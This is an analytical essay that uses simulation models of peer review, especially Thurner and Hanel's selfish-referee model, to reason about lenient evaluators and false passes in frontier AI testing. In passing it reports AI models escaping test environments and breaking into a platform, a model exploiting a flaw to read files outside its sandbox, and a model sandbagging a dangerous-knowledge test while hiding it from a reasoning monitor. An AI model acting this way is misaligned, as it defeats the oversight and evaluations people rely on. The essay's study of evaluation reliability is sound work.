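# Self-interested referees as a model for evaluating frontier AI: when evaluators let inferior systems through

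## Who judges frontier AI models, and what peer review models can say about it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The company that builds such a model and decides on its release is called the developer. Before release, evaluators inside or outside the company test what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold, then report a judgement. Scientific journals have long used a similar process, peer review, in which other scientists, known as referees, read a submitted paper and advise the editor to accept or reject it. In both settings, the judge may gain from a wrong verdict. A referee may want a rival's good paper to stay unpublished, for example, while an evaluator with a developer as a client may prefer that its unsafe model goes on sale. How much worse does selection become when some judges have such interests?

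Thurner and Hanel (2010) simulated peer review in *Peer-review in a world with rational scientists* and found that a small fraction of selfish referees can drastically lower the quality of accepted work. No published study appears to have run the same experiment for frontier AI, so applying their result to AI evaluation requires comparing the two situations part by part.

### From capability tests to the system card

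*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry association Frontier Model Forum, describes two stages in which developers typically assess a model. Testers first measure whether the model crosses a capability threshold linked to severe harm, such as substantial help with making biological weapons. If it does, the developer adds safeguards, testers try to get past them, and the developer then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable for the planned release.

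The developer publishes the results in a system card, a document released with the model that describes its tests and safeguards. The biology section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) relies on four tests of laboratory skill, each with an indicative threshold. Astra scored 55.78% on 322 virology questions, above the 31% threshold that OpenAI took from human experts. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it scored 41.36%, below the experts' 54%. On a multiple-choice test of hands-on knowledge, it answered 63.33% correctly, below the 80% threshold, but it had refused many of the questions, and the score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. OpenAI used the higher figure, found three of the four tests above their thresholds, and gave the model its "High" rating for biological risk, which brings stricter safeguards. An evaluator who wanted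 the opposite result on that test could have used the lower figure without falsifying anything.

Testers check a model's safeguards by attacking them. They write jailbreaks, prompts meant to get a model past its refusals, or hide instructions in web pages and files to hijack a model working as an agent. Gray Swan, a firm that builds automated attack tools, ran 1,810 hidden-instruction attacks on Astra. The estimated success rate over 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

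OpenAI has continued to evaluate Astra since its release, monitoring the model's work with software tools for signs of misaligned behaviour. Within three weeks of publishing the card, it had also corrected health scores that came from a misconfigured test. It had added a warning that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

Some risks depend less on the model than on company practices, such as who can access the model's files, whether anyone reads the alerts from a monitoring system, and how managers settle safety disputes. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside auditors examine these practices too, with secure access to non-public information. They grade audits on four levels of assurance, by how much the auditor must rely on the company's word. In January 2026 they placed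 the best existing practice at the lowest level and judged the top two not yet feasible. Krywko reported in September 2026, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that there is also no agreed standard for what a rigorous audit involves.

### Employees, outside organisations and government institutes

The developer's own employees do most of the testing. They know the model and its history better than any outside evaluator could, but they are judging their employer's product.

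Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer, even if the developer pays them. They include nonprofits such as METR, which assesses the risks of frontier models, and commercial firms such as Gray Swan. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers use them to check internal work, to test the model with methods the evaluators choose themselves, or to supply expertise and staff that the company lacks. The last kind of work has less to do with evaluating the developer's safety claims, so an outside organisation named in a system card has not always checked those claims.

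According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), third-party evaluators can usually query a version of the model through an interface before release, but cannot see the developer's internal systems. In 2026, some evaluators began embedding staff, who work on the developer's premises or systems for a set period. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, staff from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By mid-October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access at Anthropic.

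Government institutes also test models. The UK's AI Security Institute examined whether Astra could evade monitors that read its written reasoning, and concluded that the model has capabilities that could enable it to do so. The institute had limited testing time, could not complete its tests of the model acting as an agent, and made no claim about how well monitoring works overall. Its findings appear in OpenAI's own system card.

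These categories are less distinct in practice. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* notes that the boundary between building a test and running it is sometimes blurred. The virology questions, for example, were supplied by SecureBio, an outside organisation, but OpenAI put them to its own model.

The developer usually decides whether to release a model, no matter who tests it, as if a paper's author were also the journal's editor. OpenAI itself determined that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, which calls for its strongest protections, and itself judged those protections sufficient. The developer also largely decides whether outsiders can evaluate the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's commitment to use third parties "when available and feasible" if it thinks a deployment warrants deeper testing. Charnock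 and colleagues found similar wording at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which promise external evaluation "as appropriate". When an outside partner saw Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw to read files outside its test environment, Anthropic itself rated the incident as low severity and reported it. Independent evaluation thus depends on the goodwill of a few companies, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats this dependence as a basic weakness of the present system.

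### The organisations behind 519 evaluations

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a mapping from 2026, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation behind it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, which leaves roughly 166 from outsiders. The same outside organisations recur across developers, and developers fund some of the organisations that help evaluate them. The rest of the money comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is significantly more concentrated than chance would produce.

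The mapping can include only the ties that evaluators and funders disclose. For example, OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) in advanced mathematics, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the mathematicians who contributed did not know this, and it was disclosed only on the day OpenAI announced how its o3 model had performed. A mapping made the day before would have missed the tie. Epoch AI, the research organisation that built FrontierMath, now publicly lists its work for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though it may leave out engagements under $30,000. Undisclosed ties can only add to the developer-funded part of the outside layer, so the mapping gives a lower bound on that part.

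The 68% also needs careful interpretation. It counts all evaluations equally, so a quick benchmark run may count as much as a review of several weeks. It also depends on what developers choose to test and cite. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, which compares 186 developer release reports with 248 third-party sources, describes developers' reporting on bias, privacy, environmental effects and other social impacts as sparse and often superficial. A high internal share is not evidence that any verdict was wrong. It does show that there is an opportunity for self-interest to affect verdicts, because most published judgements on frontier models come from people whose employer wants to release the model, and some of the rest come from organisations with a financial tie to it.

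### Simulating a population of referees

It is hard to establish by observation whether such interests would do much damage, and researchers studying peer review faced the same difficulty earlier. Thurner and Hanel remark that peer review is hard to evaluate as a selection mechanism. Nobody knows the true quality of every submitted paper, which would be needed to check the referees' judgments, and no editor would replace honest referees with selfish ones to test the effect.

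An agent-based model avoids both obstacles. It is a simulation in which many individuals follow simple rules and the researcher measures the collective result. To model peer review, the researcher creates a population of scientists, gives each of their papers a quality score, and sets the rule referees use to vote yes or no. The program then simulates the journal over many rounds. The researcher can change the rule for one referee in ten, run the simulation again, and compare the average quality of the accepted papers, which is known exactly because the researcher assigned the scores.

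*A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review* (2023) describes such models as one of the preferred techniques for studying peer review as a system. Researchers have used them to study the total reviewing load, the strategies of funding agencies and, in two papers, selfish behaviour by referees. Self-interest can take forms other than spite towards rivals. Righi and Takács (2016), in *The Miracle of Peer Review and Development in Science*, start from the fact that reviewers are volunteers with no selfish reason to write a careful and impartial report. In their simulations, practices such as choosing reviewers by reputation served scientific development well. However, they could not explain how thorough and impartial reviewing could last alongside rapid scientific progress.

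A peer review model can show that a given set of rules is enough to produce a given outcome. The outcome is sometimes surprising, and can refute the intuition that many good referees will always outweigh a few bad ones. But the model cannot show how many real referees are selfish or whether selfish people behave as the rules specify, and the percentages it produces hold only for the settings chosen.

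The same holds for a recent simulation, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) modelled six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, the media, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers over 40 rounds. They tested what happens when the evaluator keeps private its benchmark questions and the weight it gives each skill. Privacy narrowed the gap between a model's score and its users' satisfaction on most benchmarks, but widened it on a few. They present the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses, not to make predictions, and acknowledge that their modelling choices partly define the gap they measure. The simulation could not have answered the question about self-interest, because its evaluator's scores come from a formula with some random noise, so the evaluator cannot choose to give a dishonest verdict.

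### False passes and false fails

A verdict on a model can be wrong in two ways. A false pass approves a system that should have been stopped. Suppose a model fails to help testers with a dangerous laboratory procedure because their prompts are clumsy. The developer then releases it without special safeguards, and users with better prompts get the help. A false fail stops a system that should have been approved. Testers might conclude that a model can break into well-defended networks unaided, leading the developer to shelve it, when the test answers had leaked into its training data and it can't break into a new target.

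Nobody in either example acted in bad faith, and honest evaluators also produce false passes. The model may contribute to them too. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so, and a monitor that read only Astra's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases. A lenient evaluator, one who passes a system that an honest and competent evaluator would fail, adds to errors that would occur anyway, so leniency is hard to detect from a single bad outcome.

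The two errors also harm different people. The public bears much of the harm from a false pass, while a false fail hurts the developer and its customers. Some of the second kind of harm can occur even when a model is released. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with safeguards that hand risky requests to a weaker model. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company set them conservatively, knowing they would also divert some legitimate scientific and security work.

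Journals make both kinds of error, but they choose among papers, whereas a safety evaluator usually has to say whether a single system meets a standard. A journal has room for only some of the papers it receives, so its referees help to rank them, and a paper's chances depend partly on what else was submitted.

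## The Thurner and Hanel model, step by step

In the journal that Thurner and Hanel simulated, a paper's chances of acceptance also depend on which papers the journal has recently accepted, because honest referees compare it with them. Thurner and Hanel released the model as a preprint in 2010 and published it in *The European Physical Journal B* at the end of 2011. The model has few enough rules to work through by hand. Doing so reproduces most of the simulation's results and shows that the model does not support some of the paper's claims.

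### Authors, papers and votes

The program creates 1,000 scientists, each of whom is both an author and a referee. Each author has a fixed average quality, drawn at random from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, so about two thirds of authors lie between 90 and 110. An author's individual papers vary around that average with a standard deviation of 5. The variances add (10² + 5² = 125), so submissions as a whole have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of √125, or about 11.2. About one submission in ten has a quality above 114, and about one in forty is above 122.

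The simulation runs for 500 rounds, and each author submits a paper every second round. Each paper goes to two referees, chosen at random from everyone except its author, who each vote to accept or reject it. The paper is accepted if both vote to accept, rejected if both vote to reject, and decided by a coin toss if they disagree.

In the model, no editor weighs the votes or chooses suitable referees. Tim Smith, a physics publisher, objected to this omission when the preprint appeared, arguing that real editors allow for conflicts of interest when they pick referees and reach decisions (Dacey, 2010, *Peer review highly sensitive to poor refereeing, claim researchers*).

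### Correct, random and rational referees

A correct referee sees a paper's quality exactly and accepts the paper if it reaches the journal's current standard. (The idea that every paper has one true quality is common in this field. Feliciani, Luo and colleagues (2019), in *A scoping review of simulation models of peer review*, found it in 35 of 44 modelling papers.) The standard moves. After each round, the program updates a running average of accepted quality, M, giving 90% of the weight to the latest round and 10% to the previous value of M. The standard, T, is then

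T = M + α × (standard deviation of the papers accepted in the last round).

The number α sets how demanding the journal is. In most runs it is zero, so a correct referee accepts any paper at least as good as the average recently accepted paper.

A random referee decides by coin toss, because of incompetence or lack of time. Thurner and Hanel cite an experiment that gives some reason to include this type. In it, 420 reviewers received a paper containing eight deliberate errors. They found two on average, and 16% found none.

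To protect their own standing, the rational referee rejects every paper better than their own average quality. They also reject papers below 90 and accept everything in between. For example, a rational referee whose average quality is 105 rejects papers of quality 110 and 85 but accepts one of 92.

The selfish referees' floor of 90 is low. More than 80% of submissions clear it, and it stays at 90 however far the correct referees raise their standard. When the journal's standard is 114, a selfish referee can still accept a paper of quality 92, which an accurate referee would never do. This contradicts Feliciani and colleagues' description of the selfish referee in this model as accurate except towards papers better than the referee's own.

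Thurner and Hanel also define the altruist, who accepts everything, and the misanthropist, who rejects everything, but leave both out of the simulation. They argue that these two types change how many papers the journal accepts but do not affect its selection for quality.

### Two referees and a coin select like one referee

Thurner and Hanel give only simulation results, but the voting rule allows a shortcut. Take a paper of quality q, and let a(q) be the probability that a referee chosen at random from the community votes to accept it. Both referees accept it with probability a². They split with probability 2a(1 − a), and the coin then lets the paper in half of the time, which contributes a(1 − a). In total,

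P(accepted) = a² + a(1 − a) = a² + a − a² = a.

A paper is therefore exactly as likely to be accepted as if one randomly chosen referee had decided alone. The second referee adds work without making the process more selective, because deciding split votes by coin flip discards any information in the disagreement. This result relies on the two referees voting independently, which they do when assigned at random from a pool of 1,000.

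The probability a(q) is an average over the three types, weighted by how common each is. If c, d and r are the shares of correct, random and rational referees, which add up to 1, then

a(q) = c × C(q) + d × ½ + r × R(q).

C(q) is 1 if the paper reaches the standard T and 0 if it does not. R(q) is the probability that a rational referee accepts the paper. It is zero below 90. From 90 upwards, it equals the share of scientists whose own quality is at least q, because the others feel threatened by the paper. The probability therefore falls as papers get better, from 84% for a paper of quality 90 to 50% at 100, 16% at 110 and 2% at 120.

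Averaging R(q) over all submissions, we find that a rational referee accepts about 33% of the papers they see, and that the accepted papers have a mean quality of about 98. This is slightly below the mean of all submissions, so a journal with only rational referees would do worse than one that chose papers at random.

### One rational referee in ten

Suppose 90% of referees are correct, 10% are rational, and α is zero. The correct referees' standard depends on which papers the journal accepts, which in turn depends on the standard. The two are consistent when the standard is about 114.

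Take 1,000 submissions at a standard of 114. About 105 of them reach it, and their average quality is 119.4. By the shortcut, each has a 90% chance that a correct referee in effect decides its fate, so about 95 get in this way. The rational referees in effect decide on 100 of the 1,000 submissions and accept 33 of them, with an average of 98.4. The journal publishes about 128 papers, with a mean quality of

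(95 × 119.4 + 33 × 98.4) / 128 ≈ 114.

The average of the accepted papers equals the standard, so the standard stays the same. The journal reaches this point quickly. If the standard starts at 100, the averages for the first four rounds are about 108, 112, 114 and 114.

In this example, rational referees make up a tenth of all referees but account for a quarter of the accepted papers. Correct referees have become selective and pass about one submission in ten, while rational referees still pass one in three.

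In the simulation, accepted quality falls from about 122 with only correct referees to about 112 with 10% rational ones, a drop that Thurner and Hanel describe as almost one standard deviation of submitted quality. The shortcut gives 114, which is close to the simulated 112. A gap of a point or two is not surprising, because the shortcut assumes an infinitely large community and leaves out chance variation between rounds.

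The figure of 122 is harder to explain. If every referee is correct, every accepted paper is at or above the standard, so the average accepted paper is above it and the standard keeps rising. At a standard of 122, the journal would accept only the best 2.5% of submissions, which would average about 126, and the standard would rise again. Nothing in the published rules would stop it at 122.

D'Andrea and O'Dwyer (2017), in *Can editors save peer review from peer reviewers?*, rebuilt the model and found the same problem. With only correct referees, the acceptance standard soon rose so high that the journal published nothing. With almost only correct referees, accepted quality settled near 141. The CoMSES catalogue of computational models lists no code for Thurner and Hanel's simulation, so nobody can easily check why it stayed at 122.

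However, even a few rational referees are enough to halt the climb. With one in a hundred, the shortcut settles at about 123, and with one in a thousand, at about 131. The fall caused by making 10% of referees rational therefore depends heavily on the starting level. It is 10 points from 122 and 27 points from 141. The journal's final level, between 112 and 114, is much better established than the fall of "one standard deviation" for which the paper became known.

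### Incompetent and indulgent referees

Thurner and Hanel found that adding 10% random referees lowers quality about as much as adding 10% rational ones. The shortcut gives a similar result, with accepted quality slightly lower for random referees (112.7) than for rational ones (114). Random referees accept half of all submissions, of average quality, while rational ones accept a third, of slightly lower quality. Random referees therefore lower quality more because they let through more papers, even though those papers are slightly better. Selfishness is not essential to the result, and someone who saw only the journal's average quality could not tell whether its bad referees were selfish or careless.

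Thurner and Hanel are right that misanthropists have no effect on average quality. A referee who rejects everything lowers every paper's chances in the same proportion, so the mix of accepted papers does not change. But the preprint leaves out altruists on the ground that they do no damage, when under the model's own rules they lower average quality more than the same number of rational or random referees. If 10% of referees accept everything and the rest are correct, even the worst submission has a 10% chance of getting in, and the shortcut puts accepted quality at about 110. The altruist is the type in the model closest to an evaluator who passes every system, whatever the reason.

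### Higher standards, lower quality

A journal might try to improve its quality by asking referees to be stricter. Thurner and Hanel simulated this by raising α from 0 to 1, which raises the standard by one standard deviation of the quality of recently accepted papers. With rational referees in the pool, the average quality of accepted papers fell significantly. They explain that only the correct referees comply and so accept fewer papers. The rational referees accept as many mediocre papers as before, so their choices make up a larger share of the papers accepted.

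In the example with 10% rational referees, the shortcut gives a fall from 114 to about 108.5. The standard rises to about 123, and the journal accepts 5% of submissions instead of 13%. The share of accepted papers that correct referees are responsible for drops from three quarters under the old standard to about a third under the new one.

For a given mix of referees, the journal's average quality is highest at α = 0, where the standard equals the average quality of accepted papers. Raising the standard makes correct referees reject papers that lie between the old standard and the new one. Those papers are better than the average accepted paper, so rejecting them lowers the average. Lowering the standard would also reduce the average, because it would admit below-average papers.

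The effect occurs only if some referees ignore the standard. In a journal with only correct referees, every accepted paper meets the standard, so raising it always raises average quality. A stricter rule can therefore improve one journal and harm another with the same written rules, depending on how many referees at each apply them.

### A network of friends

In another set of runs, Thurner and Hanel put a random 10% of the scientists into a network whose members, including otherwise correct referees, accept each other's papers regardless of quality. With no rational referees in the community, the average quality of accepted papers fell from about 122 to 117. Members got papers accepted about twice as often as outsiders, whose acceptance rate was about 5%, and members' accepted papers were much worse. Thurner and Hanel compared the outsiders' rate with a survey that had found about 8% of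 papers accepted in the first round, and concluded that the model was in the right range.

The shortcut needs one change to include the network. Each referee of a member's paper has a 0.1 probability of being a friend, so the paper's chance of acceptance is 0.1 plus 0.9 times the chance for an outsider's paper of the same quality. A member's paper with no chance on its merits is therefore still accepted 10% of the time. With no rational referees, the average quality of accepted papers settles at about 119. About 14% of members' papers are accepted, with an average quality of 107, compared with about 4% of outsiders' papers, with an average of 124.

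That is an advantage of more than three to one, larger than in the simulation. Thurner and Hanel report that the advantage is about twofold whatever the share of rational referees, but in the shortcut it shrinks as that share grows, because outsiders' mediocre papers also begin to get in. At 10% rational referees, members have about 23% of their papers accepted and outsiders about 14%. The shortcut reproduces the main finding, that a small group trading favours gains a lot and makes the whole journal worse, but it does not reproduce the exact factor of two.

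A recent simulation found much less damage than Thurner and Hanel did from a group of the same relative size. *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) modelled conferences using public statistics from two large machine-learning venues, NeurIPS and ICLR. A single ring of 10 colluding reviewers in a pool of 100 reduced the total value of accepted papers by only about 0.5%, though this percentage does not translate directly into points on Thurner and Hanel's scale.

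The difference in results more likely comes from how each model turns reviews into a decision than from how often allies meet. Each paper in the newer model has four reviewers, so a ring member's paper has about a 32% chance of reaching at least one ally, compared with 19% for a network member's paper in the older one. In Thurner and Hanel's journal, one friendly vote gives even a terrible paper at least a 50% chance of acceptance. Li and colleagues average four scores and accept the top 27% of papers, so an ally's top score rescues a paper only if it was already near the cutoff. They found that such a boost changed the decision for about 31% of the papers that received it.

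Large rings did serious harm there too. A ring of 50 in the same pool of 100 reduced accepted value by 14.8%, and one of 90 reduced it by 41.2%. The loss grew much faster than the ring, whereas in Thurner and Hanel's simulation a network that includes one scientist in ten already lowers the average by 5 points.

### How many bad referees make peer review useless?

In the abstract, Thurner and Hanel promise to quantify the fraction of bad referees at which peer review stops selecting better than chance, but the preprint contains three different answers. In the introduction, they write that unless the fractions of rational and unreliable referees stay well below 30%, peer review "will not perform better than pure chance". In the simulation results, they say that selection vanishes completely above 70% rational referees. In the conclusion, they say that it practically vanishes when a third of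 referees are rational, a third random and a third correct.

In this model, a journal that tossed a coin for every paper would accept papers with an average quality of 100, which is the chance level. The shortcut shows how far above that level the average stays for each mixture of referees.

| Referees (the rest are correct) | Accepted average by the shortcut | What Thurner and Hanel report |
|---|---|---|
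| 10% rational | 114.0 | About 10 points below the 122 of an all-correct journal |
| 10% random | 112.7 | Practically the same effect as 10% rational |
| 30% rational | 108.6 | No better than chance, according to the introduction |
| 70% rational | 102.7 | Selection vanishes above this share |
| One third rational, one third random | 103.1 | Selection practically vanishes |

With 30% rational referees, the average accepted paper is still better than about 78% of submissions. That is a poor result for a journal that could have published only the best, but it is better than accepting papers by coin toss. A more charitable reading of the introduction is that rational and random referees each make up 30%, so 60% of all referees are bad. The shortcut then gives an average of about 104, which is closer to chance but still above it.

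The figure of 70% is much more accurate. At that point, accepted quality is within 3 points of the average submission, and it falls to exactly 100 when about 90% of referees are rational. Similarly, in D'Andrea and O'Dwyer's version of the model, the average accepted paper was at the 50th percentile of submissions when 90% of referees were selfish, the same as under random selection. The claim about one third of each type is roughly fair, since only 3 of the original 22 points above average remain with that mix.

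The stronger version of the claim spread anyway. Dacey's news report repeated the one-third result along with the warning that peer review might do little better than a coin. *A simulation of disagreement for control of rational cheating in peer review* (Grimaldo and Paolucci, 2012) summarised the model as showing that a small number of rational cheaters "quickly reduces the process to random selection". Neither the simulation nor the shortcut supports that. Both support a weaker claim, that a small minority of rational referees removes much of what selection can achieve, but it takes a large majority to remove the rest. Going from no rational referees to 10% loses 8 points or more, depending on the baseline. The next 20 percentage points lose about 5 more, and the 40 after that about 6.

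Other researchers have built on the model more than on almost any other in the field. Feliciani and colleagues call it one of two "root models" for later simulations of peer review, and report that those simulations consistently found selfish and inaccurate referees to be especially harmful. The degree of harm depends on details that Thurner and Hanel had to choose. *Mechanism change in a simulation of peer review*, by the Italian simulation group LABSS, reproduced the model's high sensitivity to rational referees, then showed that small changes to the rules could make that sensitivity disappear.

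## Why a small share of bad referees can do so much damage, and when it does not

The lowest quality a selfish referee will accept is one of the rules that matter most. Thurner and Hanel's rational referee rejects papers better than the referee's own average and accepts mediocre papers down to a quality of 90. Their simulation always combines these behaviours, so we cannot tell from it which one lowers the journal's average. This matters for AI because few evaluators have a rival system to protect, and so a reason to fail good work, but anyone who gains from a favourable verdict has a reason to pass poor work.

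### Spite and indifference

D'Andrea and O'Dwyer separated the two behaviours by simulating four kinds of referee. Two kinds are impartial and accept every paper that reaches a standard. For one, the standard follows the average quality of recently accepted papers, as in the original model. For the other, it stays at 114.3, the 90th percentile of all submissions (100 + 1.28 × √125). The other two kinds are selfish and reject every paper above their own average. The "indifferent" ones behave like Thurner and Hanel's rational referees. The "conscientious" ones also reject every paper below 114.3, so they reject poor papers as reliably as an impartial referee and differ only in rejecting papers better than their own average.

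Once indifferent referees made up 90% of the pool, the average accepted paper was no better than one picked at random. Selfish but conscientious referees lowered the average very little or not at all, depending on which standard the impartial referees used. D'Andrea and O'Dwyer conclude that most of the damage comes from accepting poor work, and very little from rejecting good work.

The shortcut from the previous section, which treats each paper as if one randomly chosen referee decided on it, explains why. Only about 8% of scientists have an average above 114.3, so about 92% of conscientious selfish referees reject every paper they see. Like misanthropists, they leave the mix of accepted papers unchanged. If half of all referees are conscientious but selfish and the other half are impartial with the fixed standard, the average accepted paper falls only from 119.6 to 119.5. The journal publishes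 about 52 of every 1,000 submissions instead of 100, which is hard on scientists who submit good papers, but no bad papers get in.

The opposite case is a referee who accepts everything from 90 upwards, including papers better than their own. If 10% of referees do this, the shortcut gives an average of 112.0, compared with 114.0 for the same number of rational referees. Rational referees do slightly less damage because they reject papers better than their own, so they accept fewer papers overall and have less influence on what the journal publishes.

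A simulation calibrated with data from real journals also suggests that mild spite has little effect. In *Complex systems approach to scientific publication and peer-review system* (Kovanis, Porcher and colleagues, 2016), competitive reviewers marked a manuscript down by 5–10% only if it scored the same as their own last published paper or up to 5% higher. This changed the gap in score between published and unpublished papers by at most about 2%, whereas removing all errors by reviewers and editors widened it by 15–16%. But these competitive reviewers did not go easy on poor papers, so the simulation supports only half of D’Andrea and O’Dwyer's conclusion.

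The other half gets some support from another type of referee that D'Andrea and O'Dwyer tested, the narcissist, who accepts papers about as important as their own work and rejects the rest. Narcissists lowered the average about as much as indifferent selfish referees did. They don't want to harm competitors, but most scientists' work is of ordinary importance, so most narcissists accept ordinary papers.

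D'Andrea and O'Dwyer's main results changed little when each paper had three referees instead of two, or when the distribution of quality was skewed. But the impartial referees in their model never make mistakes, which no safety evaluator can match. Their conclusion also depends on the journal's goal, because spite is the bigger problem for a journal that mainly wants to publish the very best papers.

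The finding makes peer review models relevant to safety evaluation even where evaluators don't compete with the developers they judge. The damage comes from tolerance of poor work rather than spite, so it can arise with an employee who wants the product to ship, a contractor who wants another contract, or an evaluator who has run out of time.

### How strictness multiplies the effect

Let f_r and f_c be the shares of rational and correct referees, and a_r and a_c the proportions of submissions that they accept. By the shortcut, rational referees let in f_r·a_r of all submissions and correct referees let in f_c·a_c. The share of accepted papers that got in through rational referees is therefore

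share = f_r·a_r / (f_r·a_r + f_c·a_c).

Rational referees accept about 33% of submissions. If they make up 10% of referees, and correct referees accept 10% of submissions, the share is

0.1 × 0.33 / (0.1 × 0.33 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 27%.

If correct referees accept half of all submissions, the last term becomes 0.9 × 0.5 and the share drops to about 7%. The table extends the calculation to other fixed standards.

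| Submissions that correct referees accept | Share of accepted papers let in by rational referees | Average quality, all referees correct | Average quality, 10% rational |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 129.8 | 105.2 |
| 10% | 27% | 119.6 | 114.0 |
| 25% | 13% | 114.2 | 112.2 |
| 50% | 7% | 108.9 | 108.2 |

The rational referees behave identically in every row. Their influence depends on how many papers they accept compared with a correct referee. At the journal where correct referees accept 1% of submissions, a rational referee accepts about 33 times as many papers as a correct one. Where correct referees accept half, a rational referee accepts fewer papers than a correct one, so rational referees have less influence than their numbers would suggest.

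The quality gap also narrows when the acceptance rate is higher. At a 10% rate, the papers that correct referees let in are about 21 points better than those that rational referees let in, compared with about 10 points at 50%. Together, the two effects cut the fall in average quality to about an eighth, from 5.7 points to 0.7.

A small minority of bad referees greatly lowers the average quality of a journal's papers only if honest referees reject most submissions and the minority does not. When bad referees reject good papers, the loss is proportional to their share. If one referee in ten rejects every excellent paper, the journal loses a tenth of its excellent papers, however strict the other referees are.

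### Fixed and moving standards

With a standard fixed at 114.3, making 10% of referees rational lowers the journal's quality by 5.7 points, or half a standard deviation of submitted quality. Thurner and Hanel reported a drop of about 10 points with their moving standard. Their drop was larger because, under that standard, a journal with only correct referees started at a higher quality.

D'Andrea and O'Dwyer found that the kind of standard made relatively little difference to how quality declined as indifferent referees became more common. With 10% rational referees, the two journals are almost identical, because the moving standard happens to settle at about 114. They differ more at other mixtures. With 1% rational referees, the shortcut gives an average of about 123 with the moving standard and 119 with the fixed one, and with 30% it gives 108.6 and 107.2.

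The moving standard gives the better average in both cases, but it has a serious defect for safety purposes, because rational referees lower the standard that correct referees apply. When 30% of referees are rational, the standard falls to 108.6, and correct referees accept about 22% of submissions, including many that they would have rejected under the fixed standard. Under the fixed standard, a paper below 114.3 can get in only through a rational referee.

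AI evaluations can use a fixed or a moving standard. The 31% threshold that OpenAI applied to virology questions is fixed until the company revises it. An evaluator who asks whether a new model is about as safe as other recently released models uses a moving standard. Each false pass then makes the next system look more acceptable, even to an honest evaluator. No published study appears to have simulated this effect for AI evaluators, so it remains an inference from the journal models. A fixed threshold avoids this problem, but if it is set too low, it stays too low until someone revises it.

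### When nearly every system passes

Published evaluations of frontier AI models are very unlike the decisions of a selective journal. Developers publish system cards with the models they release, so nearly every published evaluation ends in approval. They may also hold models back without publishing anything, which makes the true failure rate hard to know.

The journal model can represent a process like this if correct referees reject only the worst 1% of submissions, those with quality below 74. Suppose 10% of referees accept everything, as a thoroughly lenient evaluator would. The average quality of accepted papers barely falls, from 100.30 to 100.27, but the chance of acceptance for a paper in the worst 1% rises from zero to 10%.

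An average is the wrong measure here because good systems do not make up for bad ones. A journal's readers can ignore a poor paper and benefit from the others. But if one released model helps someone build a biological weapon, the safety of the previous hundred models does not undo the harm. The useful measure is the probability that an unsafe system passes. Let f be the share of verdicts that come from lenient evaluators who pass everything, and m the probability that an honest and competent evaluator misses an unsafe system's faults. If each system gets one verdict and unsafe systems are no more likely than others to reach a lenient evaluator, then

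P(false pass) = f + (1 − f) × m.

Suppose that 10 systems in every 1,000 are unsafe, and that honest evaluators miss 5% of them but never fail a safe system. With only honest evaluators, 0.5 unsafe systems pass on average. If 10% of verdicts are lenient, meaning they pass the system whether or not it is safe, the probability that an unsafe system passes is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 14.5%, and an average of 1.45 pass. That is almost three times as many, yet the overall pass rate rises only from 99.05% to about 99.15%. The chance that at least one of the ten unsafe systems passes rises from 40% to 79%.

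The formula for the share of accepted papers also applies here if we count only unsafe systems. If 10% of evaluators are lenient and pass every unsafe system, while honest evaluators pass 5% of them, lenient evaluators account for 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or 69%, of the false passes, but only about 10% of all approvals. A few lenient evaluators can therefore cause most of the false passes even when the process approves almost every system, much as a few bad referees can account for a large share of the papers accepted by a very strict journal, because honest evaluators rarely pass an unsafe system.

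Leniency makes less difference when honest evaluators already miss most unsafe systems. OpenAI's reasoning monitor missed Astra's deliberate underperformance about 89% of the time. If honest evaluators missed unsafe systems at that rate, making a tenth of the verdicts lenient would raise the probability of a false pass only from 89% to about 90%. Improving the tests would help far more than eliminating the leniency.

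The formula also limits how much of Thurner and Hanel's result carries over. If 10% of verdicts are lenient, the probability of a false pass rises by at most 10 percentage points. This increase is large compared with the errors of good evaluators, but it is proportional to the number of lenient verdicts.

### Harm that averages hide

Recent simulations of scientific conferences show that individual decisions can change a lot while the average barely moves. Xing and Brian (2026), in *Looking for Bidding Teammates*, modelled strangers who recruit each other on social media, ask to review each other's papers and give them inflated scores. In their simulated conference, these arrangements displaced 70 honest papers but changed the average quality of accepted papers by only 0.002. They point out that a conference's published summary statistics would not reveal the harm.

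*CABAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated peer review of 100 synthetic papers, with a language model playing the reviewers. It paired each simulation of dishonest reviewing with an honest one that had the same papers and reviewers. Colluding reviewers more than doubled their chances of getting the papers they wanted to review. They scored these papers about two points higher on a ten-point scale than honest reviewers of the same papers did, but the effects on the whole conference were modest.

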